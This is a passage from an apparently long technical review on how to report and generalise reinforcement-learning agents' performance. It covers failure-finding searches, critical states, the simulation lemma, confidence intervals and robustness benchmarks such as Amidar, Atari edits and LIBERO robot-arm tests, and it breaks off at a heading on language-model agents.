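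A follow-up, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely rewards varied across the selected runs. In a grid with holes, the search scored 2.13 and random starts 1.49. For a robot arm early in training, the scores were 0.84 and 0.11. But for the two later versions of the arm, random starts did slightly better, at 1.68 against 1.37 and 0.17 against 0.14. There is little variety to find when an agent behaves consistently. Both studies measured the variety of the selected runs, but neither tested whether watching them helps people understand the agent. The search also changed only starting positions and, in some cases, the goal, so it would not have tried the delivery robot with glass doors.

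### Best, worst and most probable

A user may also ask what could happen next from a particular state. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) answer with three scenarios of fixed length: those with the highest reward, the lowest reward and the highest probability. They prove that finding these exactly is computationally hard as the scenarios get longer, so they approximate them. They keep the agent's policy fixed and treat the environment as a second agent that chooses among the possible outcomes of each action. A favourable environment is trained to make the agent succeed, which approximates the highest-reward scenario, and a hostile one is trained to make it fail, which approximates the lowest. For the most probable scenario, the algorithm takes the most likely outcome at every step.

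They tried this on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent crosses ice to a goal while avoiding holes. The agent moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time, and otherwise slips to one side or the other. On a small map, none of 10,000 random runs from any of seven starting cells was worse than the hostile scenario. On a larger map, an average of about 17% of the random runs were worse. A user should therefore treat the hostile scenario as a bad case, but not necessarily the worst one.

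On a third map, the hostile environment learned nothing because the agent's policy never put the agent where it could be pushed into a hole. Saulières and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of a good policy. The evidence is convincing on this map because the policy was optimal, but elsewhere a hostile environment might also learn nothing because it was trained badly. The method has no use in an environment without randomness, because a deterministic agent there has only one possible future from each state.

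### What each selection rule tells the user

Suppose 2% of the deliveries in the manager's building pass through a glass door, and the robot fails in half of those and no others, so its true failure rate is 1%.

A random sample of deliveries gives an unbiased estimate of this rate, but 20 random deliveries would include no failures about 82% of the time. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ runs to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. After 300,000 training episodes, one of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing could easily have missed the problem.

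A network that predicts failure from the starting conditions sped up the search. It learned from earlier stages of the agent's training, when the agent failed more often, on the assumption that the finished agent fails in related ways. The tester draws many possible starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. Finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In simulated driving, finding a crash took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

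Such a search would probably lead the supplier to the glass doors, but a video of the collision would look the same whether the robot failed in one delivery in a hundred or one in two. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) treat finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Finding any failure is useful for discovering unknown weaknesses, while certification requires the probability of failure. Searches for single failures also tend to converge on one failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), so the manager might learn about the glass doors but not that the robot also gets stuck in lifts.

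A supplier can recover the frequency from a deliberately skewed sample by weighting each run. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the supplier makes 100 runs, half of them through glass doors, and 25 of those fail. The raw failure rate is 25%. But glass doors are 25 times as common in the test as in the building, so each failure gets a weight of 0.04, and the estimate is $25 \times 0.04 / 100 = 1\%$. The correction works only if the supplier knows how common glass doors are in the manager's building.

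Critical states follow a different logic. They are the states in which, by the agent's own estimates, the choice of action matters most. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst action, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return after action $a$. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead subtract the average over all actions. Suppose one of four actions is worth 0 and the rest are worth 10, as at the edge of a staircase. The first measure is 10 and the second is 2.5. If only one action is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, as on a narrow plank, the first measure is still 10 but the second rises to 7.5. Huang and colleagues then group the most critical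 tenth of states into ten clusters and show the top state from each, so that the user doesn't see the same dilemma ten times.

A set of critical states can reveal an agent's misunderstanding. If a self-driving car's set includes an empty pedestrian crossing, the passenger can see that something is wrong. Missing states are harder to spot. A robot that doesn't detect glass would probably rate the approach to a glass door as ordinary corridor, so the door wouldn't appear in the set, and the manager would have to notice its absence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a considerable burden on users, who also need to know the task well. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises the further problem that two agents may act alike in the states they rate as important, so their summaries can look similar even if one is much more capable.

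The situation can also be chosen based on what the user expected the agent to do. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) begin with an action that the user wanted but the agent did not take. One network predicts the state that would have followed this action. Another works backwards from that prediction to the state in which the agent would have preferred the action. The user sees this state as a generated image beside a snapshot of the real one, and the 70-person study found that such pairs improved people's understanding of the agent. The pairs suggest what to change in the surroundings, but they do not show how the agent performed, because the generated image is a prediction and not the result of a run.

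### Videos, rates, descriptions and breakdowns

A video can show hesitation, near misses and odd routes that a success rate leaves out, but it conveys frequency poorly. Frost et al., Huang et al. and Altmann et al. all used about ten examples per agent in at least some of their experiments. Ten random videos of an agent that fails 10% of the time will contain no failure in about 35% of cases. Viewers may also miss the point of a clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which selects clips by several criteria, notes that users sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight, a serious problem when the action changes from moment to moment.

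Two agents with similar success rates can have different weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps. The second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first handled well. A passenger who saw only the average crash rates would not have known this.

Descriptions of failures help users see what to guard against. Sheidlower and colleagues told people, for example, that the robot had grasped a can but then halted before putting it in the refrigerator. They described only what physically happened and did not guess at causes. A supplier can report failures and success rates either from past runs on a related task or as the robot's own estimate for the requested task. With an estimate, users don't have to judge how similar the tasks are, but the robot must be able to estimate accurately. The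 "estimates" in this study were real results presented as estimates, so the study could examine how people use them but not whether robots can produce them.

A breakdown by condition still reports success rates, and it also shows the conditions in which the failures occurred. The supplier's 18 successes in 20 layouts might consist of 16 out of 16 with wooden doors and 2 out of 4 with glass ones. A supplier can also break a task into stages, as some robot benchmarks do, and report separately how often the robot reaches the right object and how often it grasps it. But every division leaves fewer runs in each group, and four layouts are too few to estimate the success rate with glass doors precisely. The supplier must also have recorded the type of door in each layout.

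## What mathematics guarantees when situations are similar

The manager wants to predict how the robot will do in the new building from its 18 successes in 20 other layouts. If someone can say how much two environments differ, a theorem limits how much the robot's performance can differ between them. If the supplier picked the layouts at random, statistics limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true average. Both kinds of result concern the assumption in generalisation-based explanations that performance in one place is a guide to performance in another, not whether a user understands the report.

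### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied an agent that builds a model of its world from experience and plans inside that model. Their simulation lemma specifies how accurate the model must be for the agent's returns in it to match its returns in the world. The lemma holds for any two environments with the same states and actions, so it can also be used to compare a building the supplier has tested with one the manager owns. If the floor plans differ, the buildings don't share states, so someone would first have to match positions in one with positions in the other.

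The lemma compares the expected returns of one fixed policy, $V_1(s)$ in the first environment and $V_2(s)$ in the second. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state, and that the probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a forward command works with probability 0.95 in one building and 0.94 in the other, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the distance is 0.01. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, add up the absolute differences over all outcomes instead, which gives 0.02 for the same pair of buildings. In terms of total variation, the lemma is

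$$|V_1(s) - V_2(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the value of a state is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. Let $D$ be the largest difference between any state's values in the two environments. Differences in the current reward contribute at most $\epsilon_R$ to $D$. Differences in the transition probabilities contribute at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and moving a share $\delta$ of the probability from the best possible state to the worst changes the average by $\delta$ times that range. The values of the next states also differ between the two environments by at most $D$, which adds at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \epsilon_R + \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the formula.

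With a discount factor of 0.99, identical rewards and a transition difference of one per cent, returns can range from 0 to 100 and the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$. If the robot earned a perfect 100 in the tested building, the lemma guarantees that it will earn at least 1 in the other. If it earned 95, the lemma gives a minimum of −4, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot be negative.

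Some of this is slack in the proof. As Lobel and Parr point out, the argument charges a fresh one per cent at every step, even for runs that have already diverged, and the charges soon add up to more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

$$|V_1(s) - V_2(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

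or 49.7 in the example. Nobody can improve on this without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct two environments that differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent stays in a state that pays 1 at every step. In the other, it has a one per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit, as if the robot had got stuck in a lift. The returns are 100 and 50.3.

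The same reasoning applies to success rates. After 100 steps, the overlap can be as low as $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so a robot that completes every 100-step delivery in one building might complete only 37% of them in the other. To guarantee success rates within five percentage points of each other, the transitions would have to differ by no more than about 0.05% at every step. Measuring the effects of doors, floors and passers-by that precisely would take much more work than trying the robot in the building. In Kearns and Singh's analysis, an agent needs 16 times as many visits to each state for its model when the tolerated error in the return is halved.

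The robot can still do well when the bound is large, but a small difference between the buildings no longer rules out its doing badly. The bound can also be much smaller if the differences lie where the robot rarely goes. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest transition difference with the average over the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the environments. Suppose two buildings are identical except at one doorway, where the robot's movements have completely different results, and that doorway accounts for one in 10,000 of its steps, with later steps counting for less. The original bound is useless because the largest difference is 1, but the averaged bound is about 2 out of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes a similar view of simulators.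 It argues that better guarantees must come from changing how developers train a simulator, not from sharper analysis, because Lobel and Parr have shown that the error can build up in this way.

### Smooth environments

Total variation is a poor measure for physical movement. If a command moves the robot exactly 50 cm in one building and 49 cm on the thicker carpet of another, the robot never ends up in the same place in both. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, however small the difference in position. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the distance between the two resulting states, which here is 1 cm.

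They start by separating chance from everything else. Each run draws its random numbers in advance, and the next state is then a fixed function of the current state, the action and one of those numbers. This makes it possible to compare two environments run by run, with the same luck in both. Wang and colleagues then assume that the transitions, the policy and the reward are all smooth in the sense of Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. If the next states in the two environments are never more than $\zeta$ apart, the expected returns of a policy differ by at most

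$$L_r\,\zeta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t \left(1 + \nu + \dots + \nu^{t-1}\right), \qquad \nu = L_s + L_a L_\pi .$$

Here $L_r$ is the multiple for the reward, $L_s$ and $L_a$ are the multiples for how the state and the action affect the next state, and $L_\pi$ is the multiple for how the state affects the policy's action. Their combination $\nu$ is the largest factor by which the gap between two runs can grow in one step.

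The bound depends heavily on $\nu$. Suppose the two buildings put the robot 1 cm apart at each step, the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $T$ is 100, and returns range from 0 to about 64. If $\nu$ is 0.9, perhaps because the robot keeps steering back to the middle of the corridor, the returns differ by at most 5.5, which is a useful guarantee where total variation would have given none. If $\nu$ is 1.1, the bound is over 6,000, which is useless because returns can't differ by more than about 64.

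A different starting position matters less, because the robot encounters that change only once. With $\nu$ at 0.9, starting 1 cm away changes the return by less than 0.1. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation with linear dynamics and runs of 128 steps. When they increased a shift in the starting state from 1 to 1,000, the gap between training and test reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.66, while the same increase in a shift to the transitions raised the gap from 11 to 73,300. This was one artificial environment, but it suggests that a record from the same building with a new starting point deserves more trust than one from a building with a different floor.

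Contact and collisions break the smoothness assumption. A robot that clears a door frame by a few millimetres drives on, while a robot one centimetre to the left hits the frame and stops. An arbitrarily small change in position can make the next state jump, so no fixed multiple of that change can bound the jump. The same happens when a gripper either touches a cup or just misses it. Discrete choices cause jumps in the policy, since a robot that must turn either left or right has some threshold at which a tiny change in the camera image reverses its decision. The reward also jumps if it is 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transitions between discrete states are inherently non-smooth and that their theorem doesn't apply to them. The assumptions may hold along an empty corridor, but the manager is probably more worried about doors, lifts and junctions.

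### Training across similar environments

The closeness condition of Malik and colleagues limits differences in rewards to $\xi_r$ and differences in transitions, measured in total variation distance, to $\xi_{tr}$. They cap the total reward of a run at 1, and their version of the simulation lemma then bounds the difference between any fixed policy's returns in two environments over $H$ steps by $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$. If both differences are far smaller than $1/H$, learning to generalise is trivial, because a developer can train a policy in one environment and use it in all the others. With 100 steps and a one per cent difference in transitions, the bound is 1, which is again the whole range of possible returns.

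Their proof that learning can be intractable applies when the differences are around $1/H$. It uses a family of environments that share the same binary tree, where the agent goes left or right at each of $H$ levels. In any one environment, many paths earn the full reward of 1, and a learner can find one of them quickly. Only one path earns it in every environment, and any other path earns at most $2/H$ on average across the family. Finding the shared path takes exponentially many queries, even for a learner that can jump to any state and try any action there. The result also holds when the rewards are identical and only the transitions differ slightly. They also give an efficient algorithm for environments that share deterministic transitions and have one policy that is nearly optimal from every state.

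This difficulty concerns training. A policy that had learned a path in only one of the tree environments would be easy to detect by testing it in others picked at random, because it would earn almost no reward in most of them. The number of test runs needed depends on how precise an answer the tester wants, regardless of how hard the policy was to train.

### What 20 layouts can establish

Testing a finished agent on a random sample of environments doesn't require a measure of how similar individual environments are. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates a confidence interval directly from the probabilities of each possible number of successes. For 18 successes in 20, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would occur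 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7% to 94.7% |

Even a perfect record in 20 layouts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 16.8%. If the manager wants only an upper limit on the failure rate, it is 13.9% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Comparing two robots is even harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that it takes about 356 independent trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

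The textbook shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of 77% to 103% for 18 of 20 and an interval of zero width at 100% for 20 of 20. GS and colleagues consider such approximations unsafe for reliability claims near 0 and 1. They run 10,000 simulations per test condition and accept an agent only if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%. One agent driving a simulated car failed in 4.6% of runs and didn't pass, because its upper limit was 5.1%.

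These intervals are exact only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. GS and colleagues reset the simulator with fresh random draws before every run. This is harder with physical robots because, as *Physical AI* notes, trials may share an operator or a set-up. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which is about robot hands, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts. Similarly, if a supplier reports 100 deliveries in one building, they give a fairly precise success rate for that building but count as only one observation about buildings.

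The interval also describes an average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) estimates a policy's mean performance over a distribution of environments by testing it in environments drawn at random from that distribution. For the delivery robot, 68% to 99% is a range for the average over the kind of buildings the supplier sampled. An average of 90% could come from a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten in every building, or from one that always succeeds in 90% of buildings and always fails in the rest, which may include the manager's. Several attempts in each layout could distinguish these robots, but one attempt per layout can't.

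More runs don't help if conditions change. GS and colleagues tested an agent on a simulated navigation task, and it failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs. When they added noise to both its observations and its actions, it failed in 68% of another 10,000.

### A different mix of buildings

Sometimes the target differs from the reported environments only in how common each condition is. Suppose the manager's firm has many buildings and 80% of them have narrow corridors. Of the supplier's 20 layouts, 15 had wide corridors and the robot succeeded in all of them, but it succeeded in only 3 of the 5 narrow ones. The overall rate of 90% comes from a set in which just a quarter of the layouts were narrow. For the firm's buildings, the expected rate is

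$$0.2 \times \tfrac{15}{15} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{5} = 0.68.$$

This is the same correction that recovers a failure rate from a deliberately skewed test. Each narrow layout gets a weight of $0.8/0.25 = 3.2$, and each wide one gets $0.2/0.75 \approx 0.27$.

The 68% depends mostly on five layouts. A standard measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted layouts that would be about as informative. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 7.7 here, compared with the actual 20 layouts. Even if the robot never fails in wide corridors, the interval for 3 successes in 5 gives an overall rate for the firm between about 32% and 96%. The manager therefore has good reason to stop expecting 90%, but little reason to expect 68% in particular.

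Reweighting also assumes that the condition has the same effect in both places, one of two assumptions set out in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020). If the firm's narrow corridors are also busier than the supplier's, the 60% doesn't apply to the firm. The manager could try to account for this by also separating layouts by crowding, then by door and floor type. But *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that large weights make predictions unreliable and that the variance of the estimates can rise sharply with the number of features. Four yes-or-no features define 16 kinds of building, and the supplier has only 20 layouts.

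The other assumption is that every condition in the target also occurs somewhere in the reported set. Suppose 30% of the firm's buildings have glass doors but none of the supplier's layouts had them. The weight for glass doors would be 0.3 divided by zero. There are no runs with glass doors to give more weight to, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes weighting as inapplicable in such cases without modification.

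The supplier's data describe only the other 70% of buildings. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time there, its overall success rate lies between 63%, if it always fails at glass doors, and 93%, if it never does. Another 2,000 tests with wooden doors would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not narrow the 30-point gap. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that may decline some cases. The limit on what these systems can guarantee depends on the share of target cases that the data never cover, "with no role for sample sizes".

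The supplier could, for instance, decline every building with glass doors and make a promise about the rest. But if the contract requires the robot to serve 90% of the firm's buildings, at least 20 of every 90 it serves will have glass doors, and the failure rate could reach 22% even if the robot never fails in the other buildings. To promise a lower rate, the supplier has to either run the robot in some buildings with glass doors or argue that glass doors change so little that a bound like the simulation lemma applies. That argument would be hard to defend for a door that the robot may not detect.

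## Tests of trained agents in slightly changed environments

Worst-case theorems allow a small change in an environment to halve an agent's return, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Researchers have investigated this by training an agent in one environment, making a minor change to the environment and running the agent again. These experiments test the assumption that performance carries over to similar situations. None of the researchers gave users the results as an explanation.

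### Amidar

Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-network agents, which use a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate. The agents received the four most recent frames of the game in greyscale and chose from five movements. The player scores by crossing the board's 88 track segments, and the game ends when an enemy touches the player. Every game started in the same position and nothing in it was random, so an agent could do well by learning one fixed route.

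The researchers called their editable copy of the game Intervenidar. They trained a baseline agent for about 50 million actions and saved versions of it after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million. They also trained variants that might generalise better. Two of these began every training game with 30 or 50 random actions, and three had smaller networks.

They measured the total reward that each agent collected from the changed state onwards, and the error in the agent's estimate of its return, $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$, which is positive when the estimate is too high. The second measure is useful because a low reward might only mean that the state is hard. If the agent's estimate is also low, it at least reflects that difficulty.

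The researchers made five kinds of edit to the board before play began. The benchmark agents had trained under the edited conditions, and the table shows how much reward they earned there.

| Edit | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the baseline agent's |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical piece of track | 94% |
| Start the player on a random tile | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments in advance | 77% |
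| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The baseline agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started on a random tile. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it crossed a single segment. Neither edit makes the game much harder, since even four filled segments leave 84 to collect, and the benchmark agents did fairly well under both conditions. The 14% is harder to interpret because removing enemies should make the game easier. That benchmark agent probably trained badly, and its score is a poor guide to how much reward was available.

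In the ordinary game, the agent's value estimates were close to the truth and were too low about as often as too high. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, and the errors were largest where the agent earned least. This is a problem if a robot's reported performance is its own estimate of its success rate. A delivery robot with the same flaw would overestimate its success rate most in the buildings where it does worst, and checking its estimates in familiar buildings wouldn't reveal this.

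The two edits that hurt the agent's performance most also produced the states farthest from its training data in the network's internal representation. Lee, summarising the study, adds that boards with different kinds of edits lay close together in this representation, which depended more on how far the game had progressed than on the kind of edit. Lee thinks the network could distinguish between states but was poor at relating new ones to those it had already encountered. Saliency maps often marked the score display as more important than the enemies, which Lee takes as a clear sign of memorisation.

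Starting the training games with random actions helped most. The agent whose training games began with 50 random actions got almost twice as much reward as the baseline agent, both on the edited boards and when it took over games that people had started. Some of the smaller networks also did better in the changed games. Longer training raised the reward in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it in the changed ones. Anyone who chose a saved version by its score in the ordinary game would therefore have picked one of the worse ones for a changed environment.

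### Lee's grid

Similar failures can occur without a neural network. Lee's grid agent, which used a table of values, had learned the best route from its starting cell, but its values didn't help explain the effect of the wall. It assigned similar values to two cells off that route, although the optimal policy reaches the goal from only one of them. Lee also examines a cell in the upper left corner, which the agent can't reach from its usual start. Training from more starting cells, including this one, would change the agent's values there and any explanation based on them. The explanations also depend on when training stops. Lee's snapshots, taken between 5,040 and 11,920 training episodes, show the values moving gradually towards the optimal ones, and good performance from the usual start doesn't show that the values elsewhere have converged. In both the grid and Amidar, the agents lacked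 experience away from their usual route, and their ordinary scores didn't reveal this.

### What retraining changes

Developers regularly retrain agents, and the same training procedure can produce a different policy each time. The result depends on incidental choices such as the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) asked how much agents that differ only in such choices disagree when the environment changes.

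They tested eight algorithms on Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. For each algorithm and game, they trained eleven agents with different seeds and took 30 states from a game played by one of them. They then applied dozens of edits to each state, such as removing an enemy or moving a shield, and recorded which actions the other ten agents chose. Their measure of agreement is

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 N},$$

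where $N$ is the number of agents and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their choices differ. $R$ is 1 if all the agents take the same action. If five of the ten go left and five go right, JSD is 1 and $R$ is still 0.70, so a fairly high value can hide an even split.

The best-scoring agents usually agreed with one another less than agents with middling scores did. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-networks, came closest to an exception. Its agents had relatively high scores and agreement in Space Invaders, but in Amidar they had the best scores and only moderate agreement. The VQN and VSARSA algorithms produced agents that agreed with one another but played badly. Some agents also agreed early in training, but only because they kept repeating one default action. In Space Invaders, edits lowered average agreement for five of the eight algorithms.

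An explanation can therefore stop being accurate when the developer retrains the agent. Avery and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose behaviour at a junction is explained by a stop sign. If the next version might stop, drive on or turn right at the same sign, the explanation applied only to the old version. Suppose the supplier retrains the facilities manager's delivery robot, repeats the 20 layouts and again counts 18 successes. The two failures may now be in different layouts, and the total doesn't show whether the new version handles glass doors as the old one did. A performance report should name the version of the agent it describes, and the supplier should repeat both the ordinary tests and the tests in changed conditions after each update.

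Avery and colleagues measured the agents' actions, though, rather than their success. Two robots can pass an obstacle on different sides and still both deliver the parcel. The researchers consider it implausible that agents that choose different actions would share an overall strategy, but they did not test this. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that explanations of single actions become outdated than that success rates do.

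### Easier games and lower scores

Later algorithms have the same weakness. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited 17 Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. Most of the edits make a game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and the falling coconuts are gone. One edit to Space Invaders shifts the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels. If a game is easier after the edit, a lower score can't be due to greater difficulty, and there is less need to train benchmark agents.

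All the algorithms scored lower on the edited games overall. IMPALA, the most resilient of those that learn from screen images, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 selected edits. About 130 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the edited version. Their average scores were higher on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze. Agents given a list of objects instead of an image were almost unaffected by colour changes, but they too lost much of their score on most gameplay changes.

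The researchers picked these 15 edits because most agents did badly on them and people were likely to do well. The results show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are among small changes. People also played the edited version last, when they had the most practice. An agent can still score well after a large drop. IMPALA's average across all the edited games remained above that of expert human players, so a user needs to know the score in the changed environment as well as the size of the drop.

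### Robot arms in simulation

The largest recent tests of this kind use simulated robot arms. The policies tested are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the tests are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

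Developers usually report success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A score above 90% therefore shows that a policy can repeat what it learned in training. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, two of the three policies they tested failed every time once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units of distance. The third, π0.5, lasted until about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the others never did.

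*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for four of them, in per cent.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot starts in a different pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |
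| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

On the unchanged tasks, these policies' success rates are within about three percentage points of one another. When the camera is moved, they range from 4% to 60%, and the policy that does worst then does best with a different starting pose. Users therefore need results for the particular change they expect, which a single robustness score would not give them. Some of the changes are substantial, although Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. For example, the camera may end up twice as far from the scene.

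A high success rate after a change can also be misleading, because the agent may be ignoring whatever was changed. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 15.6 points, largely because the model was ignoring the instructions. On one group of tasks it did almost as well with no instruction at all, and when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped nearly to zero.

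Changes that occur together reduce an agent's success more than their separate effects would suggest. Fei and colleagues applied six kinds of change to OpenVLA-OFT, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each combination. If dim light alone left a robot with 90% of its usual successes, and a moved camera alone left it with 80%, then independent effects would leave it with 72% under both. In the experiment, success under paired changes was consistently lower than this calculation would predict. A supplier who has tested glass doors and narrow corridors separately therefore can't safely multiply the results to predict performance in a narrow corridor with a glass door.

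### Whether reinforcement learning helps

RIPT-VLA was trained further by reinforcement learning, yet its results are almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* Starting from the same model, they trained one version to imitate 16,000 demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning. The task was to pick up an object and put it in a container. The reinforcement learning version had a 42.6% higher success rate on unseen objects and tables. It was also clearly better when objects or the robot started in new positions, but no better when only the appearance of the scene changed.

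*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training and got similar results. It reports that reinforcement learning originally averaged about 94% in training conditions and 75% outside them, compared with 78% and 55% for imitation learning.

This probably happened for the same reason that random starts helped in Amidar. Through trial and error, the arm encountered a wider range of positions, including failed grasps from which it learned to recover, while the demonstrations stayed close to a motion planner's paths. In *π_RL* (2025), however, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to changed surroundings but not significantly to different manipulation tasks.

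### Progress since 2025

Training on more varied data can reduce some weaknesses much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was different. The researchers had produced the extra scenes with the same automated method as the test scenes, so the camera result shows that training on a kind of change helps with that kind, but not that the policy would cope with kinds absent from its training data.

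Newer policies do better on the starting pose too. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% on this category of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 46.2% for the best policy in the original benchmark results. Its policy expresses movements relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and 80.03% of runs across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without training on the variants. The gap is much smaller than for most policies in 2025, but a user who knew only the standard result would expect about 3 failures in 100 runs, and the variants produced about 20.

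A bigger change also doesn't always do more harm. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three levels of severity. A policy called GR00T-N1.7 scored 59.5%, 33.5% and then 16.5% as noise in the gripper's pose increased, but 72.0%, 78.5% and then 81.5% as the severity of distracting objects increased. The benchmark designers' severity scale may not match how difficult the changes are for the policy, so a supplier can't assume that a robot that passed a severe test would also pass a milder one.

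### Language-model agents

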